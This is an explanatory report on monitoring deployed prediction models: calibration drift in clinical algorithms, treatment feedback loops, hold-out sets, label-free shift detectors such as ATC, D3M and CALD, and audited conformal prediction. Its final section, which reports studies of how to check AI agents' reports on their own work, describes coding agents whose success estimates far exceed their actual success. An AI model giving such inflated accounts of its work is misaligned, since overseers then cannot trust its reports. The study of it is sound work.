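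Missing and late inputs gave some early warning. In System A, the slope tended to be lower when data arrived late or when more of the expected inputs were missing, chiefly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished documentation. Changes in patients' age, sex and similar characteristics had little relation to it. Kopanitsa reports that the input problems came before the loss of calibration or alongside it. This is useful because a hospital can count missing inputs immediately, whereas outcomes took one to three days to arrive for System A and up to eight weeks for System C.

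This study has one author and covers one organisation. The systems are anonymous, so outsiders can't compare the results with other evaluations of the same products. Each system contributed at most 24 monthly values, and over so few months, two quantities that both drift steadily will appear related even if neither affects the other. The study is good evidence that calibration can decay while AUROC looks acceptable, but weaker evidence that missing inputs caused the decay.

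### The Veterans Health Administration's risk algorithm

A much larger study found little change for years and then a sharp fall in one measure. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm called Care Assessment Needs (CAN) to estimate each veteran's risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied one version of it to the records of 7.2 million veterans. They took one score per person each December and recorded outcomes the following March. The main threshold flagged the 10% of veterans with the highest scores.

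From 2016 to 2018, none of the six performance measures changed significantly. By 2020, however, positive predictive value had fallen from 18.3 to 14.3 percent, and the false-positive rate had risen, which corresponded to about 18,288 more veterans wrongly flagged. Overall accuracy stayed at about 90 percent and AUROC was stable, so monitoring only these two measures would have missed the change. The algorithm's probabilities also became miscalibrated for the veterans with the highest predicted risk.

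The yearly counts suggest why PPV fell.

| Year of score | Veterans with the outcome | PPV | Outcomes that the algorithm flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 48% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 18.7% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48% |

In every year, flagged veterans were nearly five times as likely as the average veteran to be hospitalized or die. The algorithm kept flagging a tenth of all veterans and still identified about half of those who were hospitalized or died, but fewer veterans had either outcome. Most of the fall in PPV therefore came from a lower base rate, not from worse ranking. This may also be why Kolla and colleagues could not reduce the drift by retraining the algorithm without the inputs that had shifted most.

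The study links the decline in PPV to the COVID-19 pandemic, but the dates only partly fit. The largest one-year drop was between the scores of December 2018 and December 2019. Outcomes for the December 2019 scores came from the 90 days ending in March 2020, mostly before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. The study's two shorter periods, 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020, both leave out the drop from 2018 to 2019. With only one score a year, the data can't show when within the year the change began.

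The decline also affected a figure that managers used to judge quality of care, the share of high-risk veterans who received a palliative care visit. That share barely changed, from 2.9 percent for the 2018 scores to 2.8 percent for the 2020 scores, so managers would have seen nothing unusual in it. But among the high-risk veterans who had such a visit, the share whom the algorithm had wrongly flagged rose from 61 to 69 percent.

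There was enough data to detect the fall in PPV. Telling a PPV of 14.3 percent from a known 18.3 percent takes outcomes for about 740 flagged people, by the formula above, and the algorithm flagged more than 500,000 people each year. Charting PPV alongside the base rate would have shown both the fall and its likely cause.

### When treatment makes a correct alert look wrong

System A's slope may also have fallen because the system was useful. Ward teams reviewed its list of high-risk patients, and if they treated those patients early and kept them out of intensive care, its predictions would look too extreme. Kopanitsa acknowledges this problem but did not model it. This explanation is less likely for System C, whose slope fell from 1.02 to 0.85, because prompt treatment doesn't usually stop a patient from having the disease the system helps diagnose.

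*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Staff respond to a high score with fluids and a steroid, and the pressure never drops. Suppose the model correctly gives 100 patients a 40 percent risk, and treatment halves that risk. About 20 will have the drop, and a chart comparing predictions with outcomes will make the model look badly overconfident. The chart would look the same if the treatment did nothing and the true risk had been 20 percent from the start.

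Retraining on these outcomes can do harm. The new model predicts a 20 percent risk for such patients, so staff stop treating them, and 40 in 100 suffer the drop in blood pressure. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes this as "updating away useful signals". With repeated retraining, the predictions may eventually settle, but not necessarily at a useful number. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50 percent without treatment and 10 percent with full treatment. The model could settle at a prediction of 30 percent, which prompts partial treatment that leaves the risk at 30 percent. The prediction is then accurate, but the patient is worse off than with full treatment.

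Feedback can also make a bad model look good. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that denies an artificial-lung treatment to patients whose predicted chance of survival is under 10 percent. The model predicts a 9 percent chance for a transplant patient with lung failure, so the hospital withholds the treatment and the patient dies. After retraining, the model predicts that such patients have no chance of survival. A CUSUM chart would never trigger an alarm, even if better equipment could now save many of them.

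### Ways to separate treatment from error

One response is to monitor only untreated patients, since treatment can't have changed their outcomes. These patients mostly have low scores, so the model's overall accuracy or AUROC on them is a poor guide to its performance on everyone else. Feng and colleagues (2022) show that this monitoring can still be valid if the evaluator looks at patients with similar scores. It works if, within each such group, the choice to treat was unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. It can also work if doctors pick out the sicker patients, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time and so doesn't look like a change.

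This approach works less well as doctors trust the model more. In one simulation, doctors treated almost everyone with a predicted risk above 50 percent. When the true risks shifted mainly among high-risk patients, the chart took much longer to detect the shift because hardly any of those patients were left untreated.

An evaluator can also give extra weight to untreated patients of a kind that doctors usually treat. If doctors leave one in five high-risk patients untreated, each of those patients counts as five. This method requires a record of everything that influenced the decision to treat. Its estimates become unstable when doctors treat almost everyone, because one untreated patient in a hundred would have to stand in for the other 99.

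Randomising the treatment removes the need to guess why doctors chose it. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared several charts in simulations of a model that predicts return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors could respond to a high score by arranging an early follow-up appointment. A simple chart that ignored the effect of these appointments was the fastest to give an alarm when risks changed for all patients, but among the slowest in some other cases. It was fastest partly because positive predictive value (PPV) had already dropped as soon as doctors started using the model.

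Randomising the appointments sped up detection when risks changed among patients who had a follow-up, because it put more patients in that group, but slowed detection when risks changed among patients who did not. The choice of measure mattered more consistently. Of the charts that allowed for treatment, the one that tested for overconfident predictions in any subgroup had the most power, but it can give an alarm because of a small group for which the model was poorly calibrated from the start.

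Another option is for the model to estimate a patient's risk both with and without the treatment. The evaluator can then compare each outcome with the estimate for the treatment the patient actually received. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach where suitable data exist, ideally from randomised trials. With ordinary hospital records, it assumes, as weighting does, that the records capture why doctors treated some patients and not others. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that change their own outcomes, also lists a method for testing whether a change in the data came from the model's influence or from something else.

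### Withholding alerts from some patients

The most direct check is to calculate scores for everyone but hide them for a random group (a hold-out set). Doctors treat these patients as they would have without the model, so their outcomes show what the model was meant to predict. In the blood pressure example, the hospital wants to know whether the untreated risk is 40 percent, in which case the model is right and the treatment works, or 20 percent. The sample-size formula gives 44 patients. If the model is right and the doctors would not otherwise have treated any of them, about 18 of the 44 will suffer a dangerous drop in blood pressure instead of about 9, so the check could lead to up to nine avoidable emergencies.

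Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding scores from some people can be more ethical than giving them to everyone, because a hold-out set confines the harm to the people in it, whereas a model that nobody can safely update gives worse predictions to everybody. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the total harm grows only with the two-thirds power of the population if the hold-out set is the right size. A health system eight times as large would have about four times the harm. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. A woman in the hold-out set would still get the usual care, but the decision about aspirin would be less well informed.

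Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, think that whether a hold-out set is defensible depends on how soon and how badly a missing score could hurt someone. They consider one defensible for SPARRA, a Scottish model that estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission over the next year, because family doctors use its score as one consideration among many and there is time to notice a problem in other ways. They call using one for the Epic Sepsis Model a "gross violation" of research ethics, with or without consent, because the patients are already very ill and treatment within minutes may save them.

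That objection holds only if the sepsis alerts help patients. Kamran and colleagues found that, before any sign of treatment, the first version of the model ranked patients no better than chance, so hiding its score would harm nobody. Chislett and colleagues note that real uncertainty about a model's benefit can exist only when it is first deployed, before anyone has established whether it works. Launch is therefore the best time to withhold alerts at random. Once a hospital has good evidence that an alert saves lives, it would have to rely on untreated patients and weighting instead, and accept less certain answers.

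Another choice is whom to leave out. Picking individuals at random gives the least biased comparison. Picking whole hospitals or wards at random gives everyone in one place the same care, but a few hospitals may not represent the rest, and patients' care then depends on where they live. Asking for volunteers respects patients' wishes best, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model retrained on their data may serve other patients badly.

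A trial that randomly assigns whole wards or hospitals to use the model or go without it can also establish whether patients do better when staff see the alerts. Even an accurate model can fail to help patients if staff ignore it. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that such trials are expensive and can last several years, by which time the patients and their care may have changed. A trial can show that an alert was worth having during those years, but the hospital still needs a chart to check whether the model's predictions have since gone wrong.

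## Monitoring when outcomes are late or missing

A chart of outcomes can't protect patients who are treated before the outcomes arrive. Outcomes took up to eight weeks for one of the four clinical systems that Kopanitsa followed. Some never arrive, for example when nobody visits a site to check what a satellite image showed. Researchers have therefore developed ways to monitor a system from its inputs and outputs alone. These methods can catch many failures early, but each relies on an assumption that only labels can confirm.

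### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of a system's accuracy is its average confidence. If a classifier's confidence averages 0.88 over 1,000 new images, the estimate is 880 correct answers. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that a well-calibrated model's average confidence should match its accuracy, but that calibration is hard to maintain when the data shift. The method therefore gives the right answer only if the confidence is still reliable in the new conditions, which is what the evaluator wants to find out. For the Air Force program, the method would have estimated accuracy at about 90 percent when the true figure was about 25 percent.

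Average confidence tracks accuracy when a shift changes the mix of easy and hard cases but not how often the system is right at each level of confidence. Suppose answers with 0.95 confidence are right 95 percent of the time, and the rest, with 0.60 confidence, are right 60 percent of the time. If the share of 0.60 answers rises from 20 to 60 percent, average confidence and accuracy both fall from 0.88 to 0.74.

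*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a refinement called difference of confidences, which estimates the fall in accuracy from the fall in average confidence. On familiar subtypes, the ResNet-50 that Su and colleagues tested was 89 percent accurate, with an average confidence of 93 percent. On unfamiliar subtypes, its average confidence fell to 84 percent, so the method would estimate its accuracy at 80 percent. Its actual accuracy was 57 percent, so this estimate is closer than the 84 percent that average confidence gives, but still 23 points too high.

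Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed a different estimator, average thresholded confidence (ATC), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). It has three steps:

1. Measure the system's accuracy on labelled cases from the old conditions. Suppose it gets 800 of 1,000 right.
2. Sort those cases by confidence and find the threshold that 80 percent of them exceed. Suppose it is 0.70.
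3. Run the system on new, unlabelled cases and count how many exceed the same threshold. If 650 of 1,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 65 percent.

ATC doesn't need calibrated scores. If every score is too high but the order is right, the threshold is higher too, and the share of cases above it stays the same. Garg and colleagues tested ATC on corrupted images, remade datasets and unfamiliar subpopulations, and its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But ATC assumes that the share of cases above the threshold matches the share of right answers. If a program gives every new detection a score of 0.9, ATC will estimate 100 percent accuracy, even if only a quarter of the detections are right. Dogah cites an earlier finding that confidence-based estimators get worse under natural shifts.

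Two later methods try to correct the confidence estimates first. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, which recalibrates each category separately and combines several confidence scores. Separate recalibration helps when one category is rare. If 95 percent of a clinic's scans are benign, a single correction will mostly fit the benign scans and may leave the confidence for the few cancer findings badly wrong.

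*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) adds a check for unfamiliar inputs. It counts every input far from the training data as an error, then applies a confidence-based estimator to the rest. If 300 of 1,000 images are far away and the estimated accuracy on the other 700 is 80 percent, the overall estimate is 56 percent. The check can help only if unfamiliar inputs are far from the training data in the network's internal representation. For the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, a standard distance measure was barely better than chance at detecting dogs.

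### Testing whether the inputs have changed

An evaluator can also test whether the inputs have changed, without using confidence. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe this as measuring the difference between two sets of inputs and raising an alarm when it passes a threshold. One way to do this is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then test it on inputs it has not seen. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess. In a test with 100 old and 100 new inputs, guessing would get 120 or more right only about 0.3 percent of the time, so a score of 120 is strong evidence of a change.

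A change in the inputs may be harmless, though. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, derive a formula that shows why. For each old case, let e be 1 if the model got it wrong and 0 if it got it right. Let r be how many times as common such cases are in the new data. If the new data contain no kind of case that was absent from the old data, then

fall in accuracy = average over old cases of (r − 1) × e

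Cases that the model gets right have error e = 0, so they add nothing to the error rate. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 old cases wrong. If cases like those 10 become twice as common, accuracy falls by 10 points. If only the mix among the other 90 changes, accuracy stays the same, but a test for changed inputs may still raise an alarm.

On one of the paper's datasets, the model predicts who has a high income. The new data came from women, fewer of whom had high incomes, and the model's accuracy rose by 9.4 points. Even so, 12 of the 15 standard detection methods tested raised an alarm almost every time.

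If the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, an evaluator can estimate r from the inputs alone by reweighting, the method that works for a camera moved to a darker site. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimation methods commonly assume this relation is unchanged, and it studies the harder case where the population changes and the data are also faulty. For example, a hospital might start admitting older patients in the same month that its laboratory starts reporting results in different units. Reweighting would then treat the change in units as a change in the patients.

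A language model that a company provides online can change while the inputs stay the same. A customer can check for this by repeating a fixed set of questions with known answers, which requires no new labels. Guan and colleagues cite a study that repeated radiology exam questions after several months and found that GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5 percent of the time. Some of this may have been ordinary randomness, so a customer should also repeat the questions on the same day to see how much the answers normally vary. This method can show that a model has changed, but not whether the model suits the customer's current cases.

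### Disagreement between models that fit the old data

Different models can fit the same training data equally well. Suppose every ripe tomato in a training set is red and soft, and every unripe one is green and hard. A classifier that uses colour and another that uses softness will both classify every tomato in the set correctly. But given a ripe yellow tomato, the first will probably classify it as unripe and the second as ripe. One of them must be wrong, and we can tell this without a label. Disagreement on new data between models that agreed on the training data is therefore a warning sign.

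An earlier method, Detectron, trains extra models to look for such disagreement, so it needs the original training data after deployment. Privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping those records. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present a method called D3M that doesn't need them. It has three stages:

1. **Train.** Developers train a classifier whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each category instead of one score. Its answer is the category with the highest average probability.
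2. **Calibrate.** They take a batch of familiar, unlabelled cases that they kept out of training. For each case, they draw scores at random from the plausible range, convert them to probabilities and pick a category at random according to those probabilities. This gives an alternative set of answers for the batch. They generate 5,000 such sets, calculate how often each differs from the classifier's own answers, and keep the highest rate. They repeat this for 1,000 batches.
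3. **Deploy.** They calculate the highest disagreement rate for a batch of new cases in the same way. They raise an alarm if it reaches a level that only 10 percent of the familiar batches reached.

Suppose each batch has 50 cases. In familiar batches, the highest disagreement is usually about 9 cases, and it reaches 12 in only a tenth of those batches. A new batch with 15 will set off an alarm.

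The random choice of categories makes D3M depend on stated confidence more than its description suggests. Unless the developers rescale the scores, the chance that a randomly picked category differs from the classifier's answer is 1 minus its confidence in that answer. The expected disagreement rate is then 1 minus the average confidence, so D3M largely tests whether confidence has fallen below its usual level. This works even if the confidence is uncalibrated, because a modest fall can set off an alarm in a large enough batch. The ResNet-50's fall in confidence from 93 to 84 percent was a poor measure of its lost accuracy, but it would have been a usable warning. D3M has almost nothing to detect if confidence doesn't fall.

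The table gives the share of batches that set off an alarm after shifts known to reduce accuracy. The last column shows results for the test that trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

| Data and shift | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | D3M, 200 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | Old-or-new classifier, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, patients from other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 99% | 82% | 98% |
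| CIFAR-10.1, a remade set of small photographs | 40% | 74% | 99% | 83% | 4% |
| Camelyon17, tumour slides from another hospital | 89% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 59% |

The remade photographs closely resemble the originals, which explains why the old-or-new classifier missed the shift. With 200 cases, D3M detected almost every shift. Its results were erratic with small batches. For example, with 50 heart patients, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs.

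A new user should expect lower detection rates than these. The researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how well D3M detected the known harmful shift. They also counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10 percent on familiar data. A hospital can apply the same false-alarm check before deployment, but it can't tune the settings to a harmful shift that hasn't happened yet.

Nguyen and colleagues also used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to test a model that predicts death within 14 days. The model was trained on data from before 2018, and its performance barely changed in later years. D3M gave few false alarms over this period compared with the other methods. In a second test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8 percent died, and gave it growing shares of patients over 85, of whom 7.8 percent died. Performance fell clearly, and all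 the methods, including D3M, detected the drop. The first test is therefore better evidence for D3M, because tests of the inputs are bad at ignoring harmless changes.

The theory behind D3M assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same. According to the theory, more data won't raise the detection rate much above the false-alarm rate if models that fit the old data already disagree with the classifier as much on old cases as on new ones. This is more likely when the classifier was poorly trained.

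### A monitor for tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, predict labels for rows in a table, where each row might describe a patient or a loan applicant. The user supplies labelled rows as examples along with the new rows, and the model labels the new rows without further training. Training a second copy to disagree with the original model would be impractical, so *When to Trust a PFN* introduces CALD, a monitor that adjusts only the last part of the model.

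CALD briefly trains that part to stay accurate on a set of labelled old rows, called the anchor, while changing the model's answers on a batch of new rows. If the new rows resemble the old ones, changing the answers on the new rows also makes those on the anchor worse. If the new rows are different, the model can do both, and its error on the anchor ends up lower. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the anchor error is lower than in 95 percent of trial runs with familiar batches.

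In the paper, CALD was tested on 14 datasets in batches of 128 rows, and a shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. These are averages of the published rates.

| Method | Alarms on seven harmful shifts | Silence on seven harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Confidence (maximum softmax probability) | 95% | 45% |
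| MMD, a test for changed inputs | 94% | 17% |

CALD gave far fewer false alarms than the test for changed inputs, but it was only slightly better than monitoring the model's confidence. With TabICL, it detected as many harmful shifts and raised somewhat fewer false alarms on harmless ones. The CALD figures use a training setting chosen with knowledge of the shifts, although a fixed setting gave similar average detection. An organisation that can run only one label-free check could reasonably start by comparing average confidence with its usual level.

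The researchers also tried raising an alarm only when both CALD and a fall in confidence indicated a problem. With TabPFN and a fixed setting, the average share of harmless shifts that triggered no alarm rose from 50 to 83 percent, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80 to 77 percent. However, the combined rule suppresses correct alarms when the model stays overconfident, so it is weakest against silent failures.

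The paper lists six kinds of failure that are out of CALD's scope:

- a change in the base rate alone
- a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes
- new categories that were absent from the old data
- inputs that somebody has designed to fool the model
- engineering errors, such as the wrong columns in a table
- poor calibration without any shift

Base-rate changes were partly detectable. When the researchers changed only the mix of categories, CALD distinguished shifted batches from ordinary ones with an AUROC of at least 0.92 on seven of ten datasets. It did little better than chance on two others, where the categories looked so similar that changing their mix hardly changed the inputs.

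### What no method can detect without labels

Guan and colleagues give updated clinical guidelines as an example of a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. A new guideline might lower the blood pressure threshold for diagnosing hypertension from 140 to 130.

| Guideline | Reading | System's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 134 | Healthy, 0.95 | Healthy |
| New | 134 | Healthy, 0.95 | Hypertension |

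As with the pneumonia model after a new drug arrives, a monitor without labels can't distinguish the two situations because it receives only the two middle columns, which makes its blindness structural in Bajaj's terms. A monitor that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time under the old guideline will also raise an alarm 5 percent of the time under the new one.

The CALD experiments confirm this. The researchers swapped the category labels and left the inputs alone, which cut accuracy by 52 to 98 points. On nine of ten datasets, CALD's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without the shift. The exception was a dataset on forest types, where the sampling had slightly altered the inputs as a side effect.

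Real changes often leave evidence outside the model's inputs. Somebody in the hospital knows when a guideline changes or a new drug arrives. The people who monitor the model should be told about these changes and treat each one as a reason to collect labels.

### Labelling a small random sample

When outcomes are late or missing, the practical solution is to send a small random sample of recent cases to people who can establish the truth, for example by reviewing the records or ordering a further test. Labeling only the low-confidence cases can miss the failure entirely. Those cases contain more errors when the system is working well, but when its confidence estimates are wrong, the errors may be in the high-confidence cases.

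Suppose a system gives 800 answers with 0.95 confidence and 200 with 0.60, and both levels are well calibrated, so its overall accuracy is 88 percent. Then conditions change, and the high-confidence answers are right only 65 percent of the time, while the low-confidence ones are still right 60 percent of the time. Overall accuracy falls to 64 percent. A reviewer who labels 50 low-confidence answers will find about 30 right, as before, but one who labels 50 answers chosen at random will find about 32 right instead of the usual 44. If the second reviewer raises an alarm at 11 or more errors, they will catch this failure 99 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 3 percent of the time when the system is working normally.

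Labels for doubtful cases are useful for improving a system. An evaluator can collect more of them without biasing the accuracy estimate by weighting each labelled case by the inverse of its chance of being labelled. If reviewers label a random 10 percent of doubtful answers and a random 2 percent of confident ones, each labelled doubtful answer counts as 10 cases and each labelled confident one as 50. Some methods select the cases predicted to contribute most to the system's error. If those predictions are based on the system's own confidence, the methods will rarely select a confident error.

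### Prediction sets and audits

A small labelled sample can also help identify which new answers are unreliable. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, do this with prediction sets. A prediction set is a list of possible answers instead of a single one, and conformal prediction is a method of building such lists so that they contain the truth at a chosen rate. In its simplest form, for a rate of 90 percent, it works like this:

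1. Collect labelled cases from current conditions, for example 99.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the system assigned to the true label. A high score means that the system considered the truth unlikely.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new case, list every label that would score 0.80 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.20.

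If the system gives a tissue slide a probability of 0.95 for tumour and 0.05 for normal, the set contains only "tumour". At 0.70 and 0.30, the set contains both labels, so the doctor knows that the slide needs another look.

The 90 percent guarantee comes from the ranking. If the new case comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. The system does not have to be accurate or calibrated, because a bad system produces larger sets.

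However, the guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorised 90 percent of a population and fails on everyone else. Its prediction sets can reach 90 percent coverage while missing the true answer for every person the model has not seen.

Their remedy is an audit model, a second classifier that predicts whether the first one's answer is right. They split the new labelled cases in two and train the audit model on one part. It can use the original inputs, the first model's confidence and other signals, such as distance from the training data. If the first model answers "tumour" with 0.99 confidence, but the audit model estimates that such answers are now right 60 percent of the time, the method uses probabilities of 0.60 for tumour and 0.40 for normal. They use the other part of the labelled cases to set the threshold for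 the prediction sets. Another version sorts cases by audit score and aims for 90 percent coverage at several levels of reliability.

The test on the tumour slides drew 90 percent of cases from the original hospital and 10 percent from another, and used 200 to 2,000 new labels. All the methods compared reached about 90 percent coverage overall. On the slides where the first model was least reliable, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of 90 percent, while the audited versions came closer with prediction sets of similar size. Retraining the whole model on the new labels produced sets that were too large and failed to separate reliable cases from unreliable ones.

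The audit model learns from new labels, so it can pick up a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, but its quality depends on how many labels it gets. A sample of 200 slides contains only about 20 from the new hospital, and the method has to divide these between its two parts. Both the audit model and the guarantee become outdated if conditions change again after the sample is taken.

### Comparing the methods

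Label-free checks use few resources per case, so an organisation can run them on every batch and label extra cases when one raises an alarm. It should keep labelling a random sample even when the checks raise no alarm, because they miss some failures.

| Method | Needs | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy estimates from confidence, such as ATC | Old labelled cases and new inputs | A rise in the share of cases the system finds hard | Confident errors |
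| Reweighting old cases | Old labelled cases and new inputs | A new mix of familiar cases | Unfamiliar inputs and changed outcomes |
| Tests for changed inputs | Old and new inputs | Many changes in the inputs, harmful or not | Changed outcomes, and whether a change does harm |
| D3M | A specially trained last layer and familiar unlabelled cases | Harmful shifts that lower confidence | Errors made with the usual confidence |
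| CALD | A tabular foundation model and labelled old rows | Many harmful changes in the inputs | Changed outcomes |
| Labelling doubtful cases only | Labels for low-confidence cases | A rise in errors among those cases | Errors among confident answers |
| Labelling a random sample | Labels for typical current cases | Any large fall in accuracy, whatever the cause | Small falls and failures in rare groups |
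| Audited conformal prediction | At least a few hundred current labels | Which kinds of answer are unreliable | Changes after the sample |

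## Checking AI agents' reports on their own work

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. It usually ends with a message saying that the task is done. Like a Patriot battery's "probable kill", this message shows only that the system finished its procedure, which may not have worked. Someone deciding which finished tasks to check needs more information, and the obvious thing to ask for is the probability that each task succeeded.

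### Where a language model's confidence comes from

There are at least four ways to get a confidence estimate from a language model. One uses the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording, not the probability that the answer is right. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia has a 50 percent chance of writing "Canberra" and a 45 percent chance of writing "The capital is Canberra". It will name Canberra 95 percent of the time, but neither wording has a probability above 50 percent. Long answers also get low probabilities, since twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each multiply to 0.36.

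An evaluator can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model that can follow the request, including those available only through a provider's service. But the model generates the percentage like any other text, without looking it up in a record of past successes, and rewording the request can change the number for the same piece of work.

A third method is to ask the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and count how often they agree. If seven of ten answers agree, the confidence is 0.7. This takes a lot of computation for agents, because every repeat means doing the whole task again. Grouping their answers is also hard, because two working repairs to a program may have hardly a line in common.

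The fourth method uses the model's internal activity, the numbers that each layer of the network computes while the model produces text. An evaluator records this activity on tasks with known outcomes and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict success from it. This requires outcome labels and access to the model's internals.

These estimates can disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a model has learned a common misconception from its training text. It may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, with high token probabilities and a stated confidence of 95 percent. A probe of the model's internal activity might still give a low score if similar activity accompanied errors on earlier questions.

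*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, which showed that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. In 2024, however, Huang and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers often got worse when they tried. Completing a task is also more complicated than knowing a fact. Repairing a program, for example, depends on a long series of edits, commands and test runs, any of which can go wrong.

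### Predicted and actual success on 100 coding tasks

Kaddour and colleagues took 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. Tests determine whether a solution works. Agents built on three models, all since superseded, attempted the tasks. Separate agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after each attempt. These estimating agents could read the code but not run it.

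| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | After | After, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

With 100 tasks, each actual success rate is uncertain by 8 or 9 points either way, so chance can't explain the gaps of 34 to 55 points after the work was finished. The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62 percent of the estimates for failed tasks were 70 percent or higher, while only 11 percent of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30 percent.

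Gemini's confidence estimates after the work averaged 77 percent, but the individual estimates were probably more extreme. Its calibration error (0.66) and Brier score (0.65) are about what would result if three quarters of the estimates were near 100 percent and the rest near zero, with the same success rate in both groups.

An operator who ignored the estimates and stated each model's actual success rate all 100 times would have had Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. Estimates from the bug-finding prompt, which scored best of the three prompts used before or after the work, were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. However, the operator would need a record of verified results to know the success rates.

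The estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than those made afterwards, even though the estimating agent had less information. AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. One possible reason is that a plausible patch (a set of changes to the code) distracts the agent from how hard the task is. For a task that involved adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent estimated a 45 percent chance of success before the work because it lacked a reference for the setting's exact name. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82 percent, but the patch failed.

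This difference is only suggestive. The 95 percent interval for Claude is 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it, so the order could easily be the reverse. Most of the intervals include 0.5, so the estimates may not have ranked the tasks better than chance.

The agents' confidence usually fell as they worked, a pattern the researchers call "cold feet". It fell in 97 percent of Claude's attempts and 71 percent of GPT's, but by about the same amount whether the attempt succeeded or failed. For Claude, it fell slightly more in the successful attempts (46 points, against 38 in the failed ones). An operator who stopped Claude's attempts when confidence dropped sharply would therefore have stopped some that were going to succeed.

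### What asking for bugs improves

In one version of the final review, the reviewing agent was prompted to look for bugs and ways the patch could fail before giving an estimate. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, a patch meant to add a missing identifier to a library catalogue's search failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85 percent chance of working, while the bug-finding reviewer gave it 25 percent after discovering that a later step would still drop the identifier.

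A model's estimates can fall without it getting better at detecting failures. GPT's fell by 12 points on failed tasks and 11 on successful ones, which improved calibration without showing which patches were bad. Claude's fell by 16 and 8 points, and Gemini's by 18 and 5, which suggests that the prompt helped those models find real faults. But with so few tasks, the differences for Claude and Gemini could be due to chance.

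For GPT, applying Platt scaling to the ordinary reviews gave an ECE of 0.01, far better than the bug-finding prompt's 0.30. If the researchers fitted and tested the scaling on the same 100 tasks, 0.01 somewhat understates the error. Platt scaling also left the AUROC at 0.58, so the corrected estimates must have stayed fairly close to 35 percent. An operator could have learned from them that most patches fail, but not which patches would fail.

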